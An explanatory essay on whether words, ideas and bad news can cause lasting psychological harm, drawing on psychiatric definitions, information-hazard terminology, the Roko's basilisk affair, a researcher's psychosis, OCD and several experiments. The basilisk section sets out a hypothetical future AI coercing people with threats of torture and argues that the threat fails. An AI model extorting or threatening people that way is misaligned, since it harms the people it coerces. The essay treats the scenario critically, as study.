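# Whether information and persuasion can cause psychological harm through language

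## What it means for language to cause psychological harm

Psychological harm is a lasting or disabling worsening of someone's mental state, as opposed to distress that passes. Few people doubt that violence, neglect and disaster can cause it, but whether language can is more contentious. Some people think certain ideas are dangerous to anyone who understands them. Others attribute the harm to repeated exposure, to the people around the listener, or to an unusually persuasive speaker. Still others think words mostly cause temporary distress and that calling it injury is an exaggeration. The question comes up for teachers, for courts, and for doctors who have to break bad news. Chatbots have made it more pressing, because they can talk with one person for hours and adjust to every reply.

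Members of the general public also differ in how strongly they believe that words can cause lasting psychological harm. Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *The Words Can Harm Scale*, measured this belief with a new ten-item questionnaire in a nationally representative sample of 956 Americans. A high score is not evidence that the belief is true, but at least one experiment suggests that holding it can change how a person reacts to a disturbing text.

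### Harm, distress, offence and changed opinions

A man who is told that his father has just died may weep for days, sleep badly and lose interest in his work. Those few words have caused him great distress, but psychiatrists would not normally say that he has a disorder. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares the six definitions published since 1980 in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The current one requires a "clinically significant disturbance in an individual's cognition, emotion regulation, or behavior" that reflects some underlying dysfunction. Since the revised third edition, every version has excluded an expectable response to a stressor or a loss, such as the son's grief. All six also exclude mere conflict between a person and society, whether over politics, religion or sex.

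A change in someone's opinions is not in itself psychological harm, even if the change is a bad one. Suppose a student reads a pamphlet and joins a small sect that her family finds absurd. The pamphlet has changed what she believes and how she lives, and her family may be right that the change is bad. But she has not suffered psychological harm unless something else is also true, for instance that she can no longer work, sleep or tell what is real. Taking offence is not psychological harm either, because it is a judgement that somebody has said something wrong, and a person can make that judgement and remain well. People are also sometimes harmed by words they never objected to, such as flattery.

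The border between distress and disorder is not sharp. Vacca and colleagues recount a long argument about it, in which the best-known contribution is from Jerome Wakefield, who complained in 1992 that the DSM never explained what a dysfunction is. He proposed that a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction", meaning that some internal mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do (a factual matter) and the results are bad for the person by the standards of their culture (a matter of values). If Wakefield is right, brain science alone could not settle how much suffering is too much.

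Everyday words for harm have also gradually widened in meaning. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls this "concept creep", and *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* summarises his argument. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at somebody weaker. The word has since spread to new settings and behaviours, such as adult workplaces, shunning and online messages, and to less severe acts, such as those that are unintentional, happen once or target an equal. Haslam found the same pattern in "trauma" and "abuse". So two people who disagree about whether words cause trauma may agree on every fact but mean different things by "trauma".

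Clinical thresholds help here because they are explicit. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Depression* describes the condition as low mood or a loss of pleasure that lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, and distinguishes it from ordinary changes of mood. *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter* explains that the ICD-11, WHO's diagnostic manual, requires five out of ten possible symptoms, one of which must be depressed mood or loss of pleasure.

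Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has three core symptoms: reliving a traumatic event through unwanted memories, nightmares or flashbacks; avoiding reminders of it; and feeling under threat when there is no danger. According to *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD)*, the ICD-11 requires these symptoms to last for at least several weeks and significantly impair the person's life. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), in *Post-traumatic stress disorder*, reports that about 70% of people worldwide experience a potentially traumatic event at some point, but only 5.6% of those develop PTSD. Up to 40% of people with the disorder recover within a year.

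Psychosis involves some loss of contact with reality. In *Understanding Psychosis*, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) lists hallucinations and delusions as the typical signs. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite the evidence and that their culture does not explain. One of NIMH's examples is the belief that people on television are sending the viewer special messages.

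These three conditions are not the only forms of psychological harm. Someone who becomes too frightened to leave the house has suffered a disabling change, whether or not it fits a diagnosis. But nearly everyone would accept conditions this severe as harm, and the distress measured by a questionnaire ten minutes after someone reads a sad story is far less severe.

The PTSD criteria also come close to specifying when exposure through language counts toward a diagnosis. The DSM requires exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence, and lists the kinds of exposure that qualify. Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024), a clinicians' summary, includes learning that such an event happened to a close relative or friend. If the event was a death or a threat of death, it must have been violent or accidental. Repeated or extreme exposure to the gruesome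 details of such events also counts, as when police officers repeatedly hear about child abuse. Media exposure does not count unless it is part of the person's work. Friedman's *PTSD History and overview*, written for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, gives televised images of the September 11 attacks as an example of exposure that does not count.

So a single phone call can meet the requirement, while a week of watching disaster footage at home cannot. The rule shows that psychiatrists already accept news, which normally arrives in words, as a possible starting point for a serious disorder, and that they give great weight to the listener's relationship to the victim. But it only determines who may receive a diagnosis, so it doesn't show that phone calls make people ill or that footage is harmless.

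### Information hazards and cognitohazards

Philosophers have also asked whether knowledge can be dangerous. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The person harmed need not be the one who learns the information. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is an information hazard because a reader might use it against other people, even though reading it hurts nobody. Information that helps one job applicant beat a less-informed rival is also a hazard to that rival.

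Bostrom's definition covers a narrow range of information. He excluded false information because he thought the ways it does damage are often obvious. He also excluded utterances that do harm by performing an act, such as a dictator's order to invade a country. These exclusions leave out many causes of psychological harm, including false diagnoses, threats and most insults.

Three of Bostrom's many categories concern what information does to the mind of the person who receives it.

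Information poses a psychological reaction hazard when it can lower someone's well-being by causing sadness, disappointment or some other psychological effect. Bostrom's example is a dying mother whose only son has been killed at war. If the letter with the news reaches her before she dies, she will spend her last days in despair. Otherwise, she will never find out. Bostrom adds that she might still be better off knowing, so the hazard is only one consideration among others. She may need to change her will, and on some theories of the good life it is bad to be ignorant of what matters most to you, even if the ignorance is pleasant. A psychological reaction hazard can also be trivial. Bostrom's father sometimes missed a big televised football match because of work and planned to watch the repeat, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen it live, always spoiled it by hinting at who had won.

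An evocation hazard is a risk that comes from how information is presented, rather than from the facts themselves. A vivid description of an event can set off mental processes that a dry account of the same facts would not.

Neuropsychological hazards arise from the way human brains happen to be built, and would not affect a more idealised mind. Bostrom speculates that some mental illnesses might result from unwanted cross-talk between parts of the mind that ought to work separately. He also gives an established example, photosensitive epilepsy, in which flickering lights or certain geometric patterns trigger seizures.

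Bostrom catalogued these harms but said he would not try to establish how common or serious they are. His paper provides a vocabulary for discussing them, but it does not provide evidence that words make people ill.

On LessWrong, a discussion forum where Bostrom's work has many readers, people shortened the term to "infohazard" and began to use it in two ways. Some meant any information that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, like the virus sequence. Others meant information that harms whoever knows it. The most famous alleged example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI. The ambiguity matters because the two kinds of information call for opposite precautions, protecting other people from the reader in the first case and protecting the reader in the second. Convergence Analysis, a research group, pointed out in a forum post that harm to the knower is only a subset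 of what Bostrom described, and that the subset had no established name.

Ray (2020), in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, proposed "cognitohazard" for information that may harm the person who knows it, taking the word from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-fiction project. Another contributor's post, *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, argued instead for keeping "infohazard" for things an individual would rather not hear and finding a new word, eventually "exfohazard", for knowledge that endangers society. Ray commented later that "cognitohazard" had not caught on either. The debate reflected a serious worry that the label "infohazard" could be abused. A leader who wants to keep misconduct quiet can call the news an infohazard, and listeners may think the secrecy is for their own good.

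A cognitohazard differs from an information hazard mainly in its victim, who is always the person taking in the information and is harmed simply by taking it in. The information need not be true, since a false prophecy that ruins someone's sleep for a year hurts the believer as much as a true one would. Ray, however, presented cognitohazards as a subset of Bostrom's information hazards, which would limit them to truths. A cognitohazard also doesn't have to be dangerous to everyone. Ray's light-hearted example was the knowledge that a shop will deliver sweets in five-pound bags, which threatens only people who cannot leave sweets alone.

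*Definition of "cognitohazard"*, a dictionary entry, gives the word's more lurid fictional sense: an image, pattern, sound or other sensory signal that directly injures whoever perceives it. In real life, a 1997 episode of a Japanese cartoon fits this description well, because it showed an explosion with a strobe effect that made some viewers ill. By the figures Bostrom cites, 5–10% of viewers had mild symptoms. Ambulances took 685 children to hospital, but nobody reported long-term damage.

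The seizures show that a signal can cause physical harm through the senses, but they don't support the idea that a sentence could work in the same way. The flashes acted through the eyes on the visual system, so a child who had no idea what the story was about was as exposed as one who followed every line. Language has to be understood to cause harm. Hearing the mother's letter read aloud would not hurt somebody who didn't know the language, but a translation would, even though every sound had changed. Bostrom also notes that some of the viewers with mild symptoms may instead have suffered from epidemic hysteria, in which symptoms spread socially.

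### Content, exposure, social environment and persuasion

If language can harm people only when they understand it, the harm could have several sources. One is the content of the message, apart from who says it, how often and in what setting. Another is exposure, which is how much, how often and how vividly a person meets the message. A third is the social environment, which covers the people around the listener, including any dependence on them, isolation from others, and the norms of the group. A fourth is persuasion, which is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. It includes manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning.

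A single sentence shows how these come apart. Take "You will die before you are forty", addressed to a healthy-looking woman of thirty-five.

Suppose a fortune-telling machine at a fair prints a card telling a woman that she has a serious heart condition. She laughs and throws the card away. If a cardiologist tells her the same thing in the same words, with her scan on the desk, she is devastated. Part of the reason is that the cardiologist, unlike the machine, gives her good grounds to believe it, so her distress is a reasonable response to what she has learned. Part of it may be the cardiologist's authority and her dependence on him, which belong to the social environment.

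Suppose instead that her husband says it. If he says it once, in a quarrel, it is a cruel remark that she may forget by the weekend. If he says it every evening for a year, she may lie awake over it even though she has never had reason to think it true. Or suppose she lives in a closed religious community whose leader has announced it as a vision. Everyone she knows believes him, she has no contact with anyone outside, and friends have begun to treat her as someone already half gone. An actress who hears the same line on stage every night goes home and sleeps well, which suggests that repetition does harm only in a setting where the words are meant.

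A human fortune-teller who wants to sell her a protective charm makes a few accurate guesses, answers her doubts one by one and raises the price as she grows more frightened. If she buys the charm, feels safe and loses only money, he has persuaded her without harming her in the clinical sense. The cardiologist, meanwhile, may do lasting damage without trying to persuade her of anything. We therefore can't infer much about how harmful a message is from how persuasive it is, or the reverse.

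Some of these versions would plainly hurt her more than others, so the harm can't come from content alone. Content still matters, though, because "You will live to be ninety" would hardly frighten her, whoever said it.

In the treatment of PTSD, content similar to the patient's symptoms can have the opposite effect. PAHO names trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy among the best-supported treatments, and many such therapies ask patients to recall, narrate or imagine the traumatic event. Patients revisit the same material that intrudes in their nightmares, but they do so in a safe and supportive setting and tend to get better. Since talking treatments can help to relieve PTSD, words can affect the processes that maintain a serious disorder. It does not follow that words can cause such a disorder as readily.

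Whether language causes psychological harm also depends partly on the listener. PAHO lists earlier trauma, a family history of mental illness, younger age and less education among the factors that make PTSD more likely after a traumatic event, while support from other people makes it less likely. Words can still be a cause of harm when the listener was already vulnerable, just as peanuts are still the cause of death when they kill someone with an allergy. But vulnerability affects how widely a finding applies, and a message that injures one listener in ten thousand calls for different precautions from one that injures half of them.

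In life these factors occur together. An abusive husband might repeat himself, cut his wife off from her friends and argue skilfully. The factors may also depend on each other, so that neither the repetition nor the isolation would have been enough to cause harm alone. The trauma reference *Glossary of terms* describes the causes of mental disorder as multiple and interlinked, and includes genes, physical health and money among them. A search for a single cause will often fail, so it is more realistic to ask how much difference each factor makes when the others stay the same.

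### How researchers can isolate a cause

The best way to hold the other factors constant is to choose at random which volunteers receive the message. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, temperament, history and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

Bellet, Jones and McNally (2018) tested the effects of trigger warnings, which tell readers to expect disturbing material. They had people read literary passages online, some of them potentially upsetting, and randomly assigned 133 to receive warnings beforehand and 137 to receive none. Those who got warnings rated themselves, and people in general, as more emotionally vulnerable should they experience trauma. They also reported more anxiety after the distressing passages, but only if they believed that words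 can cause harm.

Adding a sentence or two before the same passages changed how some readers reacted. However, the researchers randomised only the warnings, not the belief, which readers already held. Those who held it may have differed in other ways, perhaps by being more anxious to begin with. The outcome was also anxiety about a passage of literature, which is far below the threshold for any disorder.

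When researchers cannot randomly assign people to groups, they compare groups that formed on their own, such as people who watched a lot of war footage and people who watched little. These comparisons can cover serious illness and large populations, but their well-known weakness is that people choose what they read and whom they listen to. Someone who is already becoming depressed may seek out bleak material, in which case the illness explains the reading. Measuring everyone's mental state beforehand and comparing people with similar histories both help, but some doubt usually remains.

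Showing that a message caused serious mental illness requires some kind of comparison group, because such illness often occurs without any message to blame. NIMH estimates that between 15 and 100 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year. If ten million people at average risk read a novel, between 1,500 and 10,000 of them will develop psychosis within the year even if the book is harmless. Some will surely include its plot in their delusions, and their families will remember that the illness began around the time they were reading it. Even many true accounts like these would not show that the book contributed to the illness. That requires comparing the readers' rate of psychosis with the rate among similar people who did not read the book.

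Suppose somebody makes the comparison and finds the book doubles the risk. This is a relative risk, the rate among readers divided by the rate among non-readers. It sounds alarming, but the absolute risk depends on the starting rate. If the ordinary yearly rate is 50 in 100,000, a figure within NIMH's range, doubling it gives 100 in 100,000. The book then adds 50 cases for every 100,000 readers, or one for every 2,000. The other 1,999 either aren't harmed in this way by the book or would have fallen ill anyway. Among ten million readers, there would still be 5,000 extra cases.

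A second imaginary book raises the risk of depression by only a tenth. WHO estimates that 5% of adults experienced depression in 2019, or 5,000 in every 100,000. Raising that by a tenth gives 5,500, so this small relative increase adds 500 cases per 100,000 readers, ten times as many as the first book.

The same arithmetic limits what anyone can say about an individual. If the first book doubles the rate of psychosis, about half of the readers who develop it would have done so anyway, and a patient's history may not show which half that patient belongs to. The claim that a message causes harm in general can therefore be well supported even when it is uncertain whether the message harmed a particular person.

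Researchers cannot run the experiment that would settle whether language causes the gravest psychological harms, because it would require trying to cause them. Ethics committees must approve studies on human beings, and they weigh the risk to participants against the good the study might do. An experiment designed to make healthy people psychotic, or to give them PTSD, could cause lasting injury and would offer them no benefit. Consent would not solve the problem, because volunteers who knew the purpose would not hear the message in the ordinary way, and those who didn't know it would not have agreed to the actual experiment. Experimenters therefore use mild material, measure short-lived reactions and stop if a participant becomes seriously upset. They can also randomly assign people to something that ought to protect them and see whether fewer fall ill.

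Ethics committees would not approve an experiment that tried to cause severe mental illness in healthy people through words. The best-controlled studies therefore cover small, brief effects, while the evidence on lasting illness comes mostly from non-randomized comparisons and case reports. No experiment has shown words causing severe mental illness in a healthy person, but this is weak evidence that it cannot happen, because such experiments would not have been allowed. Laboratory studies that find a small rise in anxiety don't settle the question either, since most people recover from distress, even after real catastrophes.

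## Whether an abstract idea can harm the person who understands it

An abstract idea is a good test of whether content alone can injure someone. News of a death hurts because somebody has died, and a husband's nightly cruelty hurts partly because it comes from him. An argument about nobody in particular, posted online by a stranger, involves neither a death nor a close relationship.

The best case that such an argument can do harm has three premises:

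1. Some ideas imply, or seem to imply, a grave threat to anyone who grasps them.
2. Grasping such an idea is enough to frighten some people.
3. In a few of those people, the fear turns into lasting harm.

If all three are true, some abstract ideas are cognitohazards, at least for a few people.

The claim that such an idea poses a real threat is the easiest part of the argument to attack. Ideas that really endanger the people who understand them are hard to find outside fiction, and the famous candidate depends on faulty reasoning. A defender can reply that the idea only has to "seem to imply" a threat, since a false alarm frightens people just as a true one does. But if the fear rests on a mistake, correcting the mistake ought to cure it, so we would expect few lasting injuries among people with access to a good explanation.

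Understanding an idea is also probably not enough to cause fear. An atheist can know what hell is supposed to be like without fearing it. Fear seems to require some belief as well, and belief depends on what the reader already thinks, whom they trust and whether other people look worried. The defender can answer that even a tiny degree of belief is enough to cause fear if the threat is large enough. Someone who believes there is a one-in-a-million chance of endless torture may calculate that it outweighs everything else in her life.

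Lasting harm is harder to attribute to an idea, because the people who stay frightened may have been ill already, or about to become ill, and might have fixed on something else if they had never encountered it. Their vulnerability alone does not establish this. An objector has to show that without the idea, the same person would have been just as ill at about the same time, over germs or an unlocked door. The idea would then have determined what the illness was about but not whether it happened. Much of the dispute over real cases is about whether the person would have become ill anyway.

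### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligent AI, if it were benevolent and wanted to exist as soon as possible, might punish people who had known they could help create it but had not given all they could. It would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, because they could have foreseen the punishment and acted on it. Readers called the idea a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. According to LessWrong's own history of the affair, Roko meant the argument as a reason never to build such an AI, although many outsiders later took it for an attempt to recruit people to help build one.

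The obvious reply is that once the AI exists, punishing someone for what they did in 2010 would use up resources without changing what they did.

Roko tried to get around this with an idea from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists. But if your opponent is an exact copy of you, you will both choose alike, and the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Cooperating then looks sensible, even though neither choice causes the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, had proposed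 a theory on which agents who know enough about each other can cooperate like this even if they live at different times. Roko thought blackmail could work the same way, with a later agent threatening an earlier one who could predict what it would do.

That requires the earlier agent to predict the later one very well. Let *g* be what the AI gains when a person complies and *c* what it loses by punishing a person who doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that the person complies if the AI will carry out the threat, and *q* the chance if the AI is bluffing. The AI's expected gain is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* if it carries out the threat and *qg* if it bluffs. So it should punish people only if (*p* − *q*)*g* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. A human in 2010 cannot inspect the AI and cannot tell a real threat from a bluff, which makes *p* and *q* equal. The left side is then zero, and the AI gains nothing by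 punishing anyone.

Yudkowsky made essentially this argument in 2014, without the symbols. He added that nobody, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed this way even if they tried. People can also decide to ignore all such threats, which removes the point of making them. Yudkowsky also thought it obvious that an AI with humane values would not torture anybody.

The reports of distress come from very few people. Roko's post mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had worried about this sort of punishment to the point of terrible nightmares. Wikipedia's article on the forum later stated that the basilisk had given some readers nervous breakdowns. But the person Roko mentioned has since described only occasional anxiety, which faded and which others would hardly have noticed.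 It occurred during 2009–10 and earlier, and was about the general family of ideas rather than the basilisk in particular. Roko's post can't have started the anxiety, because some of it came before the post appeared in July 2010.

Other readers did worry about the basilisk itself. A critic of the forum received emails from people who were obsessing over the idea even though they knew it was silly. Gwern, a well-known LessWrong member, wrote that "only a few" users seemed to take it very seriously. Another member guessed that fewer than ten people believed it, and that somewhat more avoided the topic just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. These are impressions from people who were there, and nobody ran a survey. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly paper on the idea's debt to older religious arguments, refers to "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, which could describe a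 few frightened readers or many.

The critic who received the emails thought the basilisk could upset only readers who met four conditions. They had to accept certain ideas from the forum's core essays, believe that those ideas fitted together in one particular way, be clever enough to work out the implication unaided, and be obsessive in just the wrong way. If each condition held for one reader in ten, and the conditions were unrelated, the basilisk would upset one reader in 10,000. The rate was probably higher on LessWrong, where the conditions were surely related because the forum attracted clever people who had read the essays. The critic's view fits what we know of the affair, though it rests on one person's correspondence.

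Yudkowsky responded to the post by calling Roko an idiot, deleting the post and its comments, and banning the subject for several years. His reasons at the time were that the idea might give people horrible nightmares, and that thinking about such blackmail in enough detail might give a future AI a motive to attempt it. He later said he had never thought Roko's version would work. He was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly published it, and he feared that some undiscovered variant might work.

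The ban drew attention to the idea it was meant to suppress. People on other websites began to discuss it, many of them assuming that LessWrong's users believed it, and in 2014 *Slate* ran an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Anxious readers could not discuss their worry on the forum where they had encountered the idea, and members could not post a rebuttal there. Some readers stayed away "just in case," which suggests that Yudkowsky's alarm may have frightened people more than Roko's reasoning did. If so, part of the harm came from the social environment, because a respected founder appeared to be afraid.

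LessWrong has allowed discussion of the basilisk for years, but some people still worry about it. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post on the forum, the moderators see a new user about once a month who is anxious about the basilisk or something similar. In the past, other members would explain why there was nothing to fear, and the newcomer would often reply with an edge case that the explanation had not covered. This suggests that correcting the mistake doesn't always remove the fear, though we would also expect this pattern from someone whose anxiety doesn't depend on this particular argument.

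### Jessica Taylor's psychosis and the dispute over its causes

Jessica Taylor, who researched dangerous AI at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, suffered much graver psychological harm. She had a psychotic breakdown in October 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) recalls believing that she was intrinsically evil, had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers and was in a hell of her own making. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops for the same community.) She was catatonic for days, afraid that any movement would hurt the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, then had months of severe depression.

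Taylor's delusions resembled her work. In a sequel, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she explains that her job included thinking about scenarios in which an AI tortures astronomical numbers of people. MIRI's researchers considered these scenarios unlikely, but bad enough to matter for strategy. One way to prevent such an outcome was to imagine being the person who causes it. She describes her delusion of creating hell as "a natural extension of this line of thought".

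Even so, Taylor writes that simply encountering harmful information "was not the main problem." The main problem, in her view, was having such ideas in her head while being unable to talk about them most of the time. MIRI had become secretive, and its researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, on the grounds that open discussion would speed up its development and endanger everyone. She writes that after a year of hearing that a blog post could help to destroy the world, it was hardly surprising that she came to believe she could destroy it with subtle movements of her mind.

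Taylor recalls that an executive told her the pieces needed for human-level AI probably already existed and encouraged her to work out how to assemble them. He replied that he had not meant to say this was likely, and that he had not expected either of them to come up with a workable design. She maintains that her interpretation was reasonable at the time.

Taylor reports that talking about her experiences has made her calmer, and she hasn't found that it causes mental health problems in the people she tells. This counts against the idea that understanding the content was enough to cause harm, because going over it again should then have hurt her, and explaining it should have hurt at least some of her listeners. However, these conversations mostly took place years later, among people under no pressure to act on what they heard.

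Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave a different explanation in a comment on Taylor's first post. He argued that she and most of the others who had fallen ill were connected with a circle critical of MIRI, and that growing paranoia combined with psychedelic drugs had caused the psychoses. He said he did not have hard evidence for every point and that, as a psychiatrist, he was "obviously biased". In a later update, he wrote that he had spoken to someone who disagreed with his assessment. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the community, but not on its cause.

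Taylor answered that she had taken psychedelics before she knew that circle well. She had already begun to feel that people around her were behaving harmfully, and was relieved to discuss this. She also knew of at least two former MIRI employees who had become psychotic without much contact with the circle. Her reply weakens Alexander's explanation of the cluster, but doesn't rule out drugs as a cause of her own illness.

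Taylor had left MIRI three or four months before she became ill. The acute episode began after a psychedelic trip, which she had taken partly to try to fix several deep mental problems at once. She then lost three consecutive nights of sleep and started to hallucinate. Over the following days, anxiety about whether she could sleep made sleeping harder, and a medicine that an acquaintance suggested for the sleeplessness made the psychosis worse. She notes that sleep deprivation is a common cause of psychosis.

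The drug and the lost sleep are therefore the most likely triggers. The ideas clearly shaped the content of her delusions, and may also have contributed by keeping her under strain for months beforehand. But the resemblance between the ideas and the delusions is weak evidence that the ideas were a cause, because the content of delusions comes from whatever the person has been thinking about. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Tan recalls being in a psychiatric ward and believing that he was protecting Donald Trump from Roko's basilisk, which had taken the form of a robotic therapy cat. Few people would conclude from this that the idea of the basilisk had caused his psychosis.

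Taylor may also have been more vulnerable than most. She told a reader that there was bipolar disorder in her family and that she had been prone to scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of doing wrong. Still, she had thought of herself as fairly resilient and would not have predicted what happened. She guessed that 30% of intellectually curious graduate students would suffer in the same environment, but stressed that it was hard to say.

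She counted at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric hospitals, as well as a man who became paranoid and attacked a mental health worker. Nobody knows how many people were in this social circle, but if there were 500, NIMH's estimate of 15 to 100 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year would imply roughly zero to two cases in three years. So the cluster was probably larger than chance would produce. That doesn't tell us what caused it, since members shared many things besides ideas, including drugs, workplaces and friends. People prone to obsessive or unusual thinking may also have been more likely to join. In *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, Lopez suggests another cause, that members went through drastic changes in how they saw themselves.

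### Scrupulosity and existential obsessions

Abstract ideas frightened people long before internet forums existed. In the seventeenth century, the English preacher John Bunyan became convinced that he had committed the unforgivable sin, because he kept having the unwanted thought of giving up Christ and felt that he had finally consented to it. His autobiography, *Grace Abounding to the Chief of Sinners*, describes about two years of despair. Like the basilisk, the doctrine of an unforgivable sin can frighten only people who have heard of it.

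Today a psychiatrist might suspect obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which affects roughly one person in fifty at some point in their lives. People with OCD have unwanted thoughts that keep returning (obsessions) and do things to relieve the anxiety (compulsions). In scrupulosity, the obsessions concern sin or moral failure, and the compulsions may include repeated prayer and confession. Existential obsessions concern unanswerable questions, such as whether other people are real or whether anything has a point, and the compulsion is often an endless attempt to reason out an answer. This form of OCD can be as disabling as an obsessive fear of germs.

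Abstract ideas can be at the centre of a serious disorder, but it is less clear whether they cause it. Tek and Ulug (2001), in *Religiosity and religious obsessions in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, studied 45 outpatients in Turkey and found that 42% had religious obsessions. The more religious patients were no more likely to have them, though they should have been if contact with religious ideas caused such obsessions. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link, and because all the patients already had OCD, the study cannot show whether religion affects who develops it.

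Unwanted thoughts are common among healthy people. Radomsky and colleagues (2014) interviewed 777 students in 13 countries, and about 94% reported at least one such thought in the previous three months, often on the same themes that trouble people with OCD. To explain why most people with such thoughts are not ill, the psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed an influential theory that a passing thought becomes an obsession when someone gives it great personal significance. They might decide, for example, that it reveals a wicked character or makes a disaster more likely. In his account, they then try to suppress or neutralise the thought, which keeps it in mind.

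Rassin, Merckelbach and colleagues (1999) tested part of this theory in an experiment close to a laboratory basilisk. They connected 45 volunteers to a machine that supposedly recorded brain activity and told them all that it could detect the word "apple" in their thoughts. They also told some of the volunteers that thinking the word might give another person an electric shock. Those volunteers had more unwanted thoughts of apples, felt more discomfort and tried harder not to think the word than the others did. Both groups were given the same word, so the difference came from the belief that thinking it could hurt someone.

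This randomised experiment is evidence that an idea about thinking can make a thought intrusive and unpleasant. It also shows how much the effect depends on belief. The volunteers heard the story from scientists with impressive equipment, and the effect might have been much smaller had it come from an anonymous commenter. The experiment produced only a short spell of discomfort, which is far from OCD.

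If Rachman is right, calling an idea too dangerous to think about is risky because it tells people to treat a thought as a threat. Even a perfect rebuttal may not help much. A standard treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, has patients face the feared thought without performing the compulsion, so they learn to live with doubt. The newcomers to LessWrong who answer every explanation with another edge case may be seeking reassurance, much as a scrupulous person seeks one more confession, though nobody has assessed them clinically. One reply in *How do people stop spiraling about Roko's basilisk* makes a similar point, that people can make peace with a worry without defeating every counterargument. By contrast, *Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that "just try not to think about X" is sometimes the best option. That may suit a mildly worried reader, but deliberately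 suppressing the thought could make things worse for somebody with OCD.

### Experiments on death, determinism and gloomy statements

The idea that we will all die is abstract, and the threat it describes is grave and real. Nearly every adult understands it, and most are not ill because of it. The argument at the start of this section therefore cannot be true of people in general, though it may be true of a few.

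Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on reminders of death, most of them inspired by terror management theory, which holds that people manage their fear of death by holding on to their culture's values. In a typical study, volunteers write about either their own death or a neutral topic such as watching television. American volunteers then read one essay praising the United States and one criticising it. Greenberg and colleagues found in a well-known 1994 experiment that those who had written about death favoured the patriotic author more strongly.

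Klein and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat that experiment in *Many Labs 4*, with 1,550 participants across 17 laboratories. They found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, one of whom helped found the theory, objected that the team had not kept to its planned minimum sample sizes. When they applied those minimums, they reported an effect in the advised laboratories. A later reanalysis tried many ways of selecting the data and found little support for the effect.

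Even a successful replication would have revealed little about psychological harm, because the main outcome was how much people liked an essay's author. Supporters of the theory have often reported that thinking about death barely changes people's mood, although some later studies found an increase in fear. These experiments have not shown that thinking about one's own death for a few minutes causes lasting distress. But the volunteers had known since childhood that they would die, so the studies can't show what happens when someone first encounters a terrible idea.

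Determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything we do, might be new to more people. Vohs and Schooler (2008) had students read a passage arguing that free will is an illusion, and found that they cheated more on a later test. Genschow and colleagues (2023) later combined 145 experiments on weakening belief in free will in a meta-analysis. Texts and similar methods weakened the belief by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect. But after allowing for publication bias and small samples, there was little evidence that this changed how people behaved. Few of the experiments dealt with mental health, but the results suggest that a single reading shifts a deep belief only slightly, which makes it less likely that one reading would ruin someone's life.

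Written statements can lower people's mood for a short time. In 1968 Emmett Velten had students read 60 statements that grew gloomier, and they became more depressed than students who read neutral or cheerful ones. Researchers have used versions of his method ever since, partly because the effect wears off quickly enough for the method to be ethical. But the statements are mostly about the reader, such as being tired and discouraged, so they are not abstract ideas. Some volunteers may also have reported the mood they thought the experimenter wanted.

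There is very little controlled evidence on abstract ideas themselves, and almost none of it applies to the rare, obsessive reader whom the basilisk is supposed to harm. A more useful experiment would randomly assign people who already have such a worry to receive a careful rebuttal or to practise leaving the question unanswered, and compare how they felt some months later. It would need about 128 participants to detect a moderate difference of half a standard deviation. Recruiting that many from LessWrong would take more than ten years at the rate of one worried newcomer a month.

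## How bad news and expectation cause distress and symptoms

The effects of news about a person's own health are much easier to study than those of an abstract idea, because hospitals deliver such news every day and record what happens afterwards. Doctors often have to deliver it whatever its effect on the patient, since she can't agree to treatment for a disease she doesn't know she has. The news may distress her because it is true and terrible. It may also lead her to expect symptoms, which she can then begin to feel even if nothing is wrong with her body.

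### Suicide after a cancer diagnosis

*Suicide and cardiovascular death after a cancer diagnosis* (Fang et al., 2012) used records on 6,073,240 Swedes from 1991 to 2006 to compare people recently diagnosed with cancer to people without it. Patients were 12.6 times as likely to die by suicide in the first week after diagnosis, and 3.1 times as likely over the first year.

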